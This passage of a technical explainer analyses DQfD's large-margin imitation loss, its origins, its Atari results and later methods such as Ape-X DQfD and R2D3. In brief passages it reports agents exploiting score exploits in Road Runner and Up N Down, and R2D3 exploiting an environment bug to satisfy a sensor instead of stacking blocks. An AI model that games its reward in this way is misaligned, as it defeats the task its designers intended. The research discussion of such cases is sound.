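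An early version of DQfD fixed the demo ratio at 10%. The final version uses prioritised replay, which draws a step more often when its TD error is large. To each error it adds a constant, 1 for demonstrations and 0.001 for the agent's steps, and then raises the sum to the power 0.4. If both errors are zero, a demonstration is about 16 times as likely to enter a batch as one of the agent's own steps. (A correction to the size of each update offsets part of this.)

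### An illustration with two actions

A made-up example shows what happens when the margin loss and the reward disagree. In some state, the demonstrated action is truly worth 10 and a rival is worth 10.5. The agent has tried both, and each has one squared TD loss, sampled equally often. If $q_E$ and $q_R$ are the learned values and $\lambda$ is the weight of the margin loss, training minimises

$$(q_E - 10)^2 + (q_R - 10.5)^2 + \lambda \max(0,\; q_R + 0.8 - q_E)$$

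While the margin loss is active, setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$q_E = 10 + \frac{\lambda}{2}, \qquad q_R = 10.5 - \frac{\lambda}{2}, \qquad q_E - q_R = \lambda - 0.5$$

The agent prefers the demonstrated action only if $\lambda$ is greater than 0.5, the true gap between the two actions' values. With DQfD's weight of 1, the learned values are 10.5 for the demonstrated action and 10.0 for the rival, so the agent keeps copying the demonstrator despite accurate evidence that the rival is better. Above $\lambda = 1.3$, the demonstrated action leads by the full margin, and increasing the weight makes no further difference.

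| True values (demonstrated, rival) | Weight $\lambda$ | Learned values | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10.5 | 0.25 | 10.125, 10.375 | Rival |
| 10, 10.5 | 1 | 10.5, 10.0 | Demonstrated |
| 10, 10.5 | 2 | 10.65, 9.85 | Demonstrated |
| 10, 12 | 1 | 10.5, 11.5 | Rival |
| 10, 9.9 | 1 | 10.35, 9.55 | Demonstrated |

When the true gap is 2, the agent prefers the better action to the demonstrated one. The margin loss therefore gives demonstrated actions only a limited advantage. The agent keeps those that are slightly worse than an alternative and abandons those that are much worse, provided it has tried the alternative often enough to learn its value.

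The last row shows a cost that arises even with a perfect demonstrator. With a discount of 0.99, an action that merely delays a return of 10 by one step is worth 9.9. The demonstrated action is the right one, but it leads by only 0.1, so the loss remains active and pushes the two values apart until they differ by 0.8. The agent behaves correctly with wrong values, and the inflated 10.35 then enters the TD target of the state before. (The illustration holds the TD targets fixed, whereas in real training they would shift as well.)

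If the agent has never tried a rival action, no TD loss holds that action's value in place, so the margin loss can push it down to 9.2 and leave the demonstrated action at its true value of 10. This is the usual situation in pretraining. The two losses start to conflict when the agent tries other actions, which it may do rarely. With 18 actions and random moves 1% of the time, the agent tries any given action that doesn't have the highest value about once in every 1,800 visits to the state.

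### Reward scale and sampling frequency

The margin and its weight are in the units of the game's rewards. If the rewards in the example were three times as large, the true values would be 30 and 31.5. A weight of 1 would then give learned values of 30.5 and 31.0, and the agent would switch to the rival even though only the units had changed. *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* (2019), which uses a similar loss to push forbidden actions below permitted ones, accordingly sets the margin at 0.1 for rewards between 0 and 1.

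Atari scores vary widely, so Hester and colleagues compressed them by replacing each reward $r$ with $\mathrm{sign}(r)\log(1+|r|)$. In the game Private Eye, where some actions earn 10 points and others 25,000, this turns the rewards into 2.4 and 10.1. The same margin can then be used for many games, but the agent maximises something other than the score.

The right weight still varies between tasks. Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues (2018), in *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration*, kept DQfD's margin of 0.8 and tuned the weight on four simple control problems. The best weight was 0.00001 for balancing a pole on a cart and 1, the highest they tried, for the other three.

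The relative frequency of the two updates has a similar effect to the weight. If the agent makes ten TD updates to each action for every margin update, the condition for preferring the demonstrated action in the example becomes $\lambda/10 > 0.5$. With $\lambda = 1$, the learned values are 10.05 and 10.45, so the agent no longer prefers the demonstrated action. The influence of the demonstrations can therefore fade in states that the agent visits often, even if $\lambda$ stays fixed, and it lasts longest in states where the agent has little experience.

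### Cross-entropy instead of a hinge

The obvious alternative is the loss that behavioural cloning uses. One turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and maximises the probability of the demonstrated action:

$$J_{CE}(Q) = -\log \frac{e^{Q(s,a_E)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \frac{\partial J_{CE}}{\partial Q(s,a)} = p(a) - \mathbf{1}[a = a_E]$$

where $p(a)$ is the softmax probability of action $a$. *Adaptive action supervision in reinforcement learning from real-world multi-agent demonstrations* (2023) makes this substitution in DQfD. The gradient acts on every rival at once, in proportion to its probability, and it never quite vanishes. With two actions, the force is 0.31 when the demonstrated action leads by 0.8, at which point the hinge loss switches off, and 0.007 when it leads by 5.

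In the two-action example, cross-entropy with a weight of 1 produces an exact tie at 10.25. At a tie, it pushes only half as hard as the hinge, so its weight must exceed twice the true gap for the demonstrated action to end up with the higher value. Cross-entropy also distorts values that the hinge would leave alone. If the true values are 10 and 8, for example, it moves them to about 10.05 and 7.95. And if the agent has never tried the other action, cross-entropy keeps lowering that action's value for as long as training lasts, which leaves more for later evidence to correct.

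The two losses also give different results when demonstrators disagree. Suppose 60% choose action A in some state and 40% choose B. Without any TD loss, cross-entropy is minimised when A's value exceeds B's by 0.41, which reproduces the 60–40 split in the softmax probabilities. The hinge loss is minimised when A leads by the full 0.8, and the same would be true for a 90–10 split. The majority's choice can therefore be recovered from the resulting Q-function, but the size of the majority can't. This doesn't affect the behaviour of an agent that always takes the highest-valued action.

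We can't tell from these arguments which loss trains the better agent, but Hester and colleagues found the hinge loss better in the two games where they compared the losses.

### Where the loss came from

The formula is older than its use with Q-functions. In 2007, Ratliff, Bagnell and Srinivasa, in *Imitation Learning for Locomotion and Manipulation*, used it to teach a four-legged robot where to step and a robot hand how to grasp. Their network gave each of 961 possible footholds a score, which was not a prediction of reward, and the loss required the human operator's choice to score highest. The margin grew with distance from that choice, so a foothold beside it could score almost as well. With a constant margin, the loss reduces to the one that support vector machines use for classification.

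Kim, Farahmand and colleagues, in *Learning from Limited Demonstrations* (2013), brought the hinge into reinforcement learning. Their algorithm repeatedly estimates the Q-function of its current policy and then improves the policy. They required the expert's action to lead by at least 1 in each demonstrated state, but allowed violations at a price:

$$Q(s_i,a_{E,i}) - \max_{a \neq a_{E,i}} Q(s_i,a) \geq 1 - \xi_i, \qquad \xi_i \geq 0$$

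The slack $\xi_i$ measures how far demonstration $i$ falls short of its constraint, and the algorithm minimises the Bellman error plus a weighted sum of these slacks. The smallest permissible slack equals the hinge loss, so the constrained problem is the same as adding the weighted hinge losses to the Bellman error. The algorithm is ordinary reinforcement learning when the weight is zero and becomes pure imitation as the weight goes to infinity.

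A year later, Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Boosted Bellman Residual Minimization Handling Expert Demonstrations*, pointed out that the Bellman error and the constraints in this scheme can conflict. In the early rounds the current policy may be nothing like the expert's, and under a bad policy the expert's action need not have the highest value. They therefore replaced the equation for the current policy with the Bellman equation for the best possible policy, under which a good expert's actions should have the highest values or nearly so. Their objective, a Bellman error plus $\lambda J_E$, led directly to DQfD's. On 100 randomly generated tasks, their method did better than either reinforcement learning or classification alone, and about as well as Kim and colleagues' algorithm. DQfD used the same combination to train a deep network, and kept using it while the agent played.

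In a companion paper, *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning* (2014), Piot and colleagues studied demonstrations without rewards. They observed that any set of action scores is the optimal Q-function for some reward, $R(s,a) = q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\max_{a'} q(s',a')]$. Training on the margin loss alone therefore implies a reward function, but it need not be the task's reward. Piot and colleagues added a penalty that favours scores whose implied reward is zero for most state-action pairs. DQfD has the task's rewards and uses them in its TD losses.

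### The objection from flawed demonstrations

Gao and colleagues object that a supervised loss makes the agent copy the demonstrations, good or bad. They built a small grid world with two routes to a goal and gave the agents demonstrations of the longer one. Both DQfD and their own method learned the long route in pretraining. During reward fine-tuning, their method found the short route, but DQfD stayed on the long one.

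The two-action arithmetic explains why this task is hard for DQfD. The only reward is 1 at the goal, so every true value lies between 0 and 1, and with a discount of 0.99 a ten-step detour lowers the value by less than 0.1. With a margin of 0.8, a weight of 1 and equal sampling, the loss would preserve a demonstrated detour of any length. Exploration may also have contributed. Gao and colleagues' agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, whereas DQfD takes the highest-valued action almost every time and so is unlikely to find a different route.

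In a racing game, they corrupted 30%, 50% or 80% of a trained agent's demonstrations by replacing the chosen action with the lowest-valued one. Performance fell most for behavioural cloning and less, but still heavily, for DQfD, while their method was robust. With recordings of three non-expert human players, DQfD led at first, but their method soon overtook it. DQfD also did badly when the reward was the square of the car's speed, which has a large numerical range. That result is consistent with the dependence on reward scale, but is little evidence of how DQfD handles flawed demonstrations.

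Their method, normalised actor-critic, has no separate imitation loss. It uses a softmax policy $\pi_Q$ computed from the Q-values, and its main update changes the log-probability of a recorded action in proportion to

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) - Q(s,a)$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is the TD target. If the action turns out better than its current value, its probability rises and that of the other actions falls. If it turns out worse, the reverse happens. Cross-entropy would raise the probability of every demonstrated action regardless of the result. The method therefore needs recordings that include rewards, and so does DQfD.

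DQfD's defenders can reply that the margin loss expresses a preference whose strength can be adjusted. The slack variables exist because experts make mistakes. Kim and colleagues set the weight per demonstration to 1 for an optimal expert and 0.01 for a flawed one, and in a simulated braking task their algorithm performed well with an expert who acted at random half the time. Reinforcement learning without the margin loss also performed well, so this result shows that flawed demonstrations need not do harm, but not that they helped. Hester and colleagues' agent beat the best human demonstration in 14 of 42 games, which would be impossible if the loss restricted it to copying the demonstrations.

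Engineers can also withdraw the loss over time. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) takes demonstrations from a rule-based controller and reduces their share of the training data from 60% to zero over the first 1,000 episodes. It also filters by Q-value so that the margin loss doesn't enforce suboptimal actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (Jing, Ma and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar idea to the policy, treating the expert's guidance as a soft constraint on exploration.

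This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that someone knows how good the demonstrations are. A single weight also applies equally to the good and bad actions in a recording. Even with a tuned weight, DQfD's performance dropped early in fine-tuning on two of the four tasks Chen and colleagues tested. They attribute the drop to the agent having to correct what it had learned from imperfect experts. In a lunar landing task, DQfD learned more slowly and ended with a worse score when the expert's actions were noisy. Kim and colleagues noted that each demonstration could have its own margin, but left open how to choose the margins.

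A more radical approach takes no preferences between actions from the demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) reports that a Q-network pretrained only on the actions in a language model's advice tends to reproduce the wrong ones too, and then has to unlearn them. It proposes Value Warmstart, which uses the demonstrations only to estimate the value of each state, and starts every action in a state at that value. The agent then doesn't have to unlearn the demonstrator's mistakes, but it also starts with no preference for the demonstrator's good actions.

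## What did the original DQfD experiments show?

When Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, the demonstrations gave it a long head start over an agent trained on reward alone. In a few games it also scored far higher than agents trained only by imitation or only on reward. But Hester and colleagues measured only scores, not how often the trained agent still chose the human's actions, so we can only infer how much of the demonstrated behaviour survived.

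### The experiment

Hester and colleagues chose the games at random. A human played each one between 3 and 12 times, stopping when the game ended or after 20 minutes. The recordings ranged from 5,574 steps for Road Runner to 75,472 for Q-Bert. The human was far better than reward-trained agents at Private Eye and Pitfall but much worse at Breakout and Pong, and won none of the recorded Pong games.

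DQfD trained on these recordings for 750,000 updates and then played for 200 million steps. Hester and colleagues compared it with two baselines:

- PDD DQN learned from reward alone. It had the same network, prioritised replay and 10-step returns as DQfD, but no demonstrations, pretraining, margin loss or weight penalty.
- The imitation baseline used only behavioural cloning, with no TD loss and no play during training.

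Both reward learners used the log-compressed rewards. Each result is an average over four training runs. Hester and colleagues tuned the settings informally on six games and then kept them fixed for all 42.

### The head start and the best scores

Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher than PDD DQN in 41 of the 42 games. On average, PDD DQN took 83 million steps to catch up. DQfD's early advantage matters most when the agent has to learn on a real system.

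The long-run advantage was less consistent. For each game, Hester and colleagues list every agent's best average score over any 3 million steps. By this measure, PDD DQN beat DQfD in 22 of the 42 games, though often narrowly. DQfD beat all earlier published results in 11 games, but PDD DQN scored higher than DQfD in four of them (Alien, Asteroids, Battle Zone and Gravitar), so demonstrations weren't needed to beat the earlier results in those four.

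Demonstrations made the biggest difference in some games where random moves rarely lead to a reward. DQfD scored 4,638 in Montezuma's Revenge and 42,457 in Private Eye, while PDD DQN scored 0.1 and 154. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) describes an agent designed for such games, which earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. DQfD outscored it in four of the six hard games that both agents played. Hester and colleagues concluded that demonstrations can take the place of smarter exploration.

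Researchers have since made progress on these games without human demonstrations. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, built an agent that discovers its own multi-step skills. It outscored the agents they compared it with in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, although none of the agents earned a positive score in Pitfall. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, set records in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture among methods that use no game-specific knowledge. Their program finds successful runs by repeatedly resetting the simulator to promising states, then uses those runs as demonstrations to train a policy.

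### Games where DQfD fell short of the human

By Hester and colleagues' count, DQfD beat the human's best game in 14 of the 42 Atari games and the human's worst in 29. (In their per-game table, one of the 14, Amidar, is just below the best demonstration, at 2,325 against 2,341.) In the other 13, even DQfD's best 3 million steps averaged less than the human's worst game:

| Game | Human, worst | Human, best | Imitation | DQfD | PDD DQN |
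|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 9,690 | 29,160 | 474 | 4,738 | 6,197 |
| Asteroids | 14,170 | 18,100 | 1,267 | 3,796 | 3,918 |
| Beam Rider | 12,594 | 19,844 | 366 | 5,173 | 5,401 |
| Gravitar | 2,950 | 13,400 | 248 | 1,685 | 2,796 |
| Ice Hockey | −4 | 1 | −13.5 | −9.6 | −2.0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 32,300 | 34,900 | 576 | 4,638 | 0.1 |
| Ms Pac-Man | 31,781 | 55,021 | 692 | 4,696 | 3,684 |
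| Name This Game | 11,350 | 19,380 | 3,745 | 5,188 | 8,717 |
| Pitfall | 3,662 | 47,821 | 183 | 57 | 0.0 |
| Private Eye | 70,375 | 74,456 | 43,048 | 42,457 | 154 |
| Q-Bert | 80,700 | 99,450 | 5,134 | 21,793 | 20,694 |
| Seaquest | 56,510 | 101,120 | 196 | 12,362 | 1,863 |
| Solaris | 2,840 | 17,840 | 3,590 | 2,617 | 4,157 |

Much of the human's skill never reached the agent in the first place. The imitation baseline scored worse than the human in every game, and in most games it couldn't even reproduce all of the human's recorded actions. Hester and colleagues suggest that the human may have used information missing from the agent's input, which is only the last four frames of the game.

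Reward training can also help an agent carry out more of what the human demonstrated. In Montezuma's Revenge, DQfD scored eight times as much as the imitation baseline, while training on reward alone achieved nothing. The demonstrations probably showed the agent where the rewards were, and practice taught it to reach them without dying. Even so, DQfD scored only 14% as much as the human did in their worst game.

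Pitfall is the clearest case of the opposite. DQfD's best average was 57, less than a third of the imitation baseline's 183. In an earlier version of the experiments, DQfD's score fell once it began to play. Hester and colleagues blame the reward. The first positive reward is seven screens away, so with a discount of 0.99 it is worth almost nothing at the start, while the penalties are close by. If they are right, the reward gave the agent little incentive to follow the human through the hazards, so losing the demonstrated behaviour was a correct response to a badly specified goal.

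The imitation baseline also beat DQfD in Solaris and, by about 1%, in Private Eye. These comparisons are only indirect evidence of loss, because the imitation baseline was a separate network and not DQfD's own pretrained policy.

### Removing one loss at a time

To find out which parts of DQfD mattered, Hester and colleagues removed either the margin loss or the 10-step TD loss and retrained the agent on Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert. Without the margin loss, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. Removing the 10-step loss lowered the initial scores nearly as much.

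In the earlier version, Hester and colleagues ran a similar test on Private Eye, with a fixed demonstration ratio and no 10-step loss. The agent pretrained without a margin loss didn't recover during the 50 training iterations they plotted. They described the Private Eye results as representative of all 42 games.

The two games in the final version show that the margin loss can make a large difference, but not that it usually does. Hester and colleagues chose games in which DQfD had set records. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare et al., 2016) also classifies both games as hard to explore, meaning that local, mostly random exploration doesn't lead to a high-scoring policy. The margin loss may matter much less in Boxing, where PDD DQN reached 99.3 points without demonstrations and DQfD reached 99.1.

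The test removed the margin loss from both pretraining and fine-tuning, so worse pretraining could account for the whole difference, and adding more games wouldn't rule this out. To show whether the loss protects demonstrated behaviour during reward fine-tuning, an experiment would have to pretrain with it and then remove it when fine-tuning begins.

### Other ways of using the demonstrations

Hester and colleagues compared DQfD with three other methods on the same two games. Replay buffer spiking fills the buffer with demonstrations at the start and lets the agent's own steps gradually overwrite them. Human experience replay keeps the demonstrations and mixes them into every batch. Neither method has pretraining or a supervised loss. The third, ADET, is essentially DQfD with cross-entropy in place of the large margin loss. All the methods used the same demonstrations, prioritised replay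 and 10-step returns.

DQfD did best in both games, and ADET also did much better than the other two methods. Good data alone was therefore not enough for a Q-learning agent in these games. But the two weaker methods lack both pretraining and a supervised loss, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

The comparison with ADET is cleaner because the main difference is the shape of the loss. Hester and colleagues think cross-entropy did worse because it keeps pushing the action values apart, which conflicts with the TD loss. The loss weight may also have contributed. The same weight doesn't give the two losses the same strength, and Hester and colleagues don't report tuning it separately for cross-entropy.

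### How often the agent saw the demonstrations

In the final version of DQfD, the demo ratio depends on prioritised replay, which was introduced in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015). The agent draws step $i$ with probability proportional to $p_i^{0.4}$. The priority $p_i$ is the size of the step's TD error when the agent last trained on it, plus 1 for a demonstration step or 0.001 for one of the agent's own steps.

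For five games, Hester and colleagues plotted the ratio of how often the agent drew demonstrations to how often uniform sampling would have drawn them. This ratio rose during training in Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge. In most other games, it settled at a nearly constant level, which differed between games. Even at a ratio of 7, the top of the plot's scale, most of each batch could still be the agent's own experience. The 17,949 demonstration steps for Montezuma's Revenge would be 1.8% of a million-step buffer, the size Schaul and colleagues used, and so about 13% of each batch at that ratio.

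Hester and colleagues attribute the rise to demonstrations becoming more useful as the agent reaches new screens. A simpler explanation may also apply. In games with rare rewards, the agent spends most of its time in familiar places where nothing happens, so its own steps become easy to predict and their TD errors shrink, while the priority of a demonstration can never fall below 1. The margin loss may also keep TD errors on demonstrations from disappearing, because it pushes values away from those that would minimise the TD losses.

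A simplified calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose demonstrations make up 1.8% of the buffer and always have a TD error of 0.5. If the agent's own steps also have an error of 0.5, the agent draws demonstrations 1.5 times as often as it would under uniform sampling. If the error on its own steps falls to 0.05, the ratio rises to 3.7, and at 0.01 it reaches 6.4, even though the demonstrations are no more useful than before.

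The rate at which new steps arrive counteracts this. In Schaul and colleagues' method, each new step enters the buffer with the highest priority, so that the agent trains on it at least once. A step with a small error may then never be sampled again before newer data overwrite it. The agent never overwrites demonstrations, so they can always be sampled again.

The ratio also overstates the influence of the demonstrations. To correct for uneven sampling, prioritised replay multiplies each update by a weight proportional to

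$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of steps in the buffer. A step drawn $\rho$ times as often as under uniform sampling therefore contributes $\rho^{1-\beta}$ times as much on average. DQfD starts with $\beta = 0.6$ and raises it to 1 during training. With a ratio of 6.4, a demonstration contributes 2.1 times as much at $\beta = 0.6$, 1.4 times as much at 0.8 and no more than under uniform sampling at 1. The demonstrations' influence on the network can thus stay flat or fall while the plotted ratio rises.

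### Did the pretrained network survive the switch to reward?

Hester and colleagues argue that pretraining with all four losses is critical because it gives the agent a coherent representation "that is not destroyed by the switch in training signals". The learning curves offer some support for this. In Hero, DQfD started near the level of imitation and then improved, a pattern the earlier version describes as typical of many games.

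But DQfD keeps the demonstrations and the margin loss while it learns from reward, so its pretraining in effect continues. The stable scores could come from this continued training rather than from anything special about the pretrained network. Hester and colleagues say that the agent must keep using the demonstrations after pretraining. Their example is the poor result of replay buffer spiking, but this is weak evidence because that method also lacks pretraining and a margin loss.

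The tests with missing losses don't settle the matter either. An agent that starts with low scores probably didn't learn a good policy in pretraining, so reward training had little to destroy. One result from the earlier version counts against the claim. When Hester and colleagues left the TD loss out of pretraining on Private Eye, the agent did worse at first, but the difference disappeared as it learned values during play, so the full combination was not critical to the later result in that game.

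A brief collapse could also fail to appear in the curves, because each point averages a million steps of play. An agent could lose much of its skill in the first 50,000 steps, recover by 200,000 and still have a good first score.

### Road Runner and the limits of scores

The human's best score in Road Runner was 20,200, while DQfD reached 50,200 and PDD DQN reached 51,688. Agents usually get such scores through the exploit mentioned earlier, which looks nothing like human play. In Hester and colleagues' results, DQfD stayed ahead of PDD DQN for the first 36 million steps and then matched it. We can't tell from the scores whether DQfD started out playing like the human and later switched to the exploit, or kept part of the human's style and found another way to score. If it switched, the demonstrations sped up learning but the demonstrated behaviour largely disappeared.

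The same doubt applies to other games in which DQfD beat the human. Bellemare and colleagues define a score exploit as a way to maximise the score without achieving the game's stated objective, and they list Kung-Fu Master and Up N Down alongside Road Runner as games where agents find one through simple exploration. In Up N Down, DQfD scored 82,555 and PDD DQN 82,139, about five times the human's best. The similar scores suggest that the two agents played in much the same way, although only DQfD was trained on human demonstrations.

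Hero is better evidence that something survived. DQfD scored 105,929, slightly more than the human's best game, while PDD DQN reached only 22,290 with the same amount of play. DQfD must have learned something from the human that PDD DQN didn't learn from reward alone. Even here, it isn't clear whether the agent still plays like the human or only follows a similar route. Hester and colleagues planned to measure in future work how their agents' play differed from the human's. They could have made a first check without new games by counting how often the trained network still gave the human's recorded action the highest value.

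## Did DQfD's successors still need the margin loss?

Most of DQfD's successors either omitted the margin loss or performed almost as well without it. DDPGfD and R2D3 learned difficult tasks without any supervised loss, and Ape-X DQfD scored about as well without the margin loss as with it. All three still trained on the demonstrations, including their rewards. The main counterevidence comes from a version of DQfD that learned its reward from human judgements. When its developers gradually switched off the margin loss, its scores fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where exploration is very hard.

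### Robot control with demonstrations in the buffer

In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) left the margin loss out of their robot agent, DDPGfD. The loss compares the demonstrated action with the best of the others, so it needs a list of actions. A robot arm has no such list because its joint velocities vary continuously. A fixed margin would also make little sense there, since a velocity almost identical to the demonstrated one would have to be worth 0.8 less.

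DDPGfD has a critic, $Q(s,a)$, and a separate policy network, the actor, which outputs one action $\pi_\theta(s)$ for each state. The actor learns by following the slope of the critic:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\; \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\right]$$

If the critic gives a slightly faster movement a higher value, the actor learns to move faster. This update has no term for matching the human's action, so the demonstrations affect behaviour only through the values. Each successful demonstration ends with a reward of 10, and TD learning carries that reward back along the recorded steps until the states on the human's path have high values.

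DDPGfD keeps the demonstrations in the replay buffer permanently and gives them a priority bonus, as DQfD does. The bonus has less influence than it seems to because DDPGfD fully corrects for uneven sampling ($\beta = 1$) from the start. On average, each demonstration step then counts as much as any other step in the buffer. The usual 100 demonstrations came to about 2,500 steps, so their combined weight would average 10% once the robot had added 22,500 steps of its own, about 750 full-length episodes. It isn't clear how much pretraining the agent had, because the pseudocode lists a number of pretraining updates among its inputs but has no pretraining loop.

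Vecerik and colleagues tested DDPGfD on four simulated insertion tasks, such as pushing a peg into a hole. On all four, it outperformed the same algorithm without demonstrations, even when that algorithm received a hand-tuned reward for getting closer to the goal. Purely supervised imitation did poorly on every task. On one task, inserting a flexible clip, DDPGfD needed only one demonstration.

DDPGfD usually finished in a quarter to half as many steps as the human, so it kept the goal but not the human's timing. These experiments show that demonstrations can work without a supervised loss, but Vecerik and colleagues didn't test whether adding one to DDPGfD would have helped.

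### Ape-X DQfD

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) used the same 42 Atari games and human recordings as DQfD. Its agent, Ape-X DQfD, ran 128 copies at once and gave much more weight to distant rewards, with a discount of 0.999 instead of 0.99. It had no pretraining stage. From the first update, 25% of each batch came from the demonstrations and 75% from the agent's own play. It kept the margin loss, but applied it only to the human's highest-scoring episode of each game.

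The new agent did far better than DQfD in the games where rewards are rarest. The table also gives scores for Ape-X DQN, a similar agent that learned without demonstrations.

| Game | Human, best | DQfD | Ape-X DQfD | Ape-X DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 4,638 | 29,384 | 2,500 |
| Pitfall | 47,821 | 57 | 3,997 | −0.6 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 42,457 | 100,747 | 50 |
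| Hero | 99,320 | 105,929 | 112,042 | 31,656 |
| Ms Pac-Man | 55,021 | 4,696 | 12,857 | 11,255 |
| Seaquest | 101,120 | 12,362 | 13,604 | 392,952 |

Pohlen and colleagues then removed parts of the agent and retrained it on six games. Without demonstrations, scores collapsed in the games with rare rewards. In games that an agent can explore well with random moves, such as Seaquest, the demonstrations made no difference or hurt performance. Removing only the margin loss had no significant effect, whereas DQfD had done much worse without it.

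Pohlen and colleagues think this is most likely because they applied the loss to just one recording of each game. Most of the Atari games had five recordings, so if these were of similar length, the loss acted on about 5% of each batch. The lack of pretraining may matter just as much, since Ape-X DQfD can try overrated actions and correct their values from the beginning. The experiment didn't vary the two factors separately, so it shows only that this agent didn't need a weak form of the loss.

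Under the heading "Imitation vs. inspiration", Pohlen and colleagues also asked how closely the agent still resembled the human. They plotted the points the agent and the human collected over time in their best games of Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pac-Man. The agent beat the human's score in Hero, matched it in Montezuma's Revenge and fell short in Ms Pac-Man. In all three it used its time more efficiently, which they take as a strong sign that it wasn't purely imitating. That seems right, but an agent that followed the human's exact route without hesitating would produce the same kind of curve, so the plots show a change of pace but not how much of the human's route the agent kept.

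### R2D3 and the demo ratio

R2D3 dropped the supervised loss. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019), in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, designed it for tasks that can't be solved by replaying a recorded demonstration. In each of their eight tasks, the agent must use objects in the right order to reach a large apple in a 3D world. In one, it has to find a bat, knock a ball off a stand, carry the ball to a sensor and walk through the door that opens. Positions, colours and often shapes change in every episode. The agent sees only what is in front of it, so it uses a recurrent network to remember earlier steps.

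According to the pseudocode, training starts from a newly initialised network, with no pretraining. The learner draws each sequence in a batch from the demonstrations with probability $\rho$, the demo ratio, and otherwise from the agent's own experience. It applies a five-step TD loss to every sequence, with no term that favours the human's action.

With 100 demonstrations per task, R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks and matched or beat the average demonstrator on four. Behavioural cloning learned none, and R2D3 without demonstrations never earned a positive reward on any task in at least 10 billion steps of training. An agent labelled DQfD also failed on all eight, but it was R2D3 without memory and lacked the original algorithm's pretraining and margin loss. Its failure therefore shows the value of memory but is not evidence about the margin loss.

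One of the two unsolved tasks turned out to need better data. Humans had succeeded in only 54% of the recorded demonstrations for that task. After Gulcehre and colleagues collected 30 more demonstrations, all their agents solved it.

To find the best demo ratio, Gulcehre and colleagues trained 120 agents: five for each of four ratios on each of the six learnable tasks. They counted an agent as successful if it reached the large apple in at least 75% of its last 25 episodes. Lower ratios did better overall. A ratio of 1/256 was best on four tasks, and all the ratios did about equally well on the other two. With 32 sequences in a batch, a ratio of 1/256 means one demonstration sequence in every eight batches, on average, whereas Ape-X DQfD's ratio of 25% would have meant eight in every batch.

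Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that a higher ratio may make the network overfit to the demonstrations and generalise less well. This is plausible for tasks that change in every episode, since 100 recordings cover few of the possible layouts. It may not apply to Atari games, which start nearly the same way each time. The demonstrations matter even when the ratio is small, since R2D3 learned nothing at a ratio of zero.

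### Demonstrations as guides to exploration

So few demonstrations can have such a large effect because they change what the agent tries. In the bat-and-ball task, Gulcehre and colleagues tested five agents trained with demonstrations and five trained without them after half a billion steps. None of the ten earned any reward in 200 test episodes. But the agents with demonstrations were already picking up the bat and raising it, while the others rarely touched it and did so even less as training continued. After 4 billion steps, three of the five agents with demonstrations earned a reward in almost every episode, and they later became more efficient than the humans.

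The same thing happened in a task where the agent has to push a block onto a sensor of the same colour. The agent's own rewards began to drive progress only after about 20 billion steps. At 5 billion, the agent without demonstrations was wandering at random, while R2D3 spent much more of its time in the relevant parts of the room and moved the blocks far more often. By 12 billion steps, R2D3 was pushing blocks into the recess that held the sensor, as the humans had done, but it hadn't yet learned that the colours had to match.

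This can happen without a supervised loss because the demonstrations contain the reward. TD learning gives high values to the recorded steps that lead to the apple, and the network generalises some of that value to similar situations. An agent that picks high-valued actions will then move towards the bat or the blocks long before it has received any reward itself. If the human's route leads to reward, the agent's own experience then reinforces it, but nothing in the training objective favours that route over one that yields more reward.

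R2D3 found such a route in a task that requires stacking two blocks so that one stays against a wall sensor and keeps a door open. All the demonstrators stacked the blocks. R2D3 instead discovered a bug that kept the sensor on after a block was gone, provided the block had been pressed against it in a precise way. When Gulcehre and colleagues fixed the bug, R2D3 learned to stack. It could therefore learn the demonstrated method, and what it learned depended on which methods the environment rewarded.

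A margin loss might have discouraged the trick in states that appeared in the recordings, but we can't tell whether it would have been strong enough. It would also have discouraged improvements the designers wanted. In the task with the bat, the controls made it awkward for humans to rotate a held object, and R2D3 did better by not copying their clumsiness.

### When the reward is learned, and sometimes wrong

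Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, kept DQfD's pretraining, its permanent demonstrations and its margin loss, but took away the game score. A second network, the reward model $\hat r$, had to learn the reward from comparisons between pairs of clips, each lasting 1.7 seconds. It learned to predict which clip the judge would prefer:

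$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\sum_{o\in\sigma^1}\hat r(o)}}{e^{\sum_{o\in\sigma^1}\hat r(o)} + e^{\sum_{o\in\sigma^2}\hat r(o)}}$$

Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips and $o$ is a single observation. In most runs, a program judged the clips using the true score, which let Ibarz and colleagues run many experiments. In others, people judged them.

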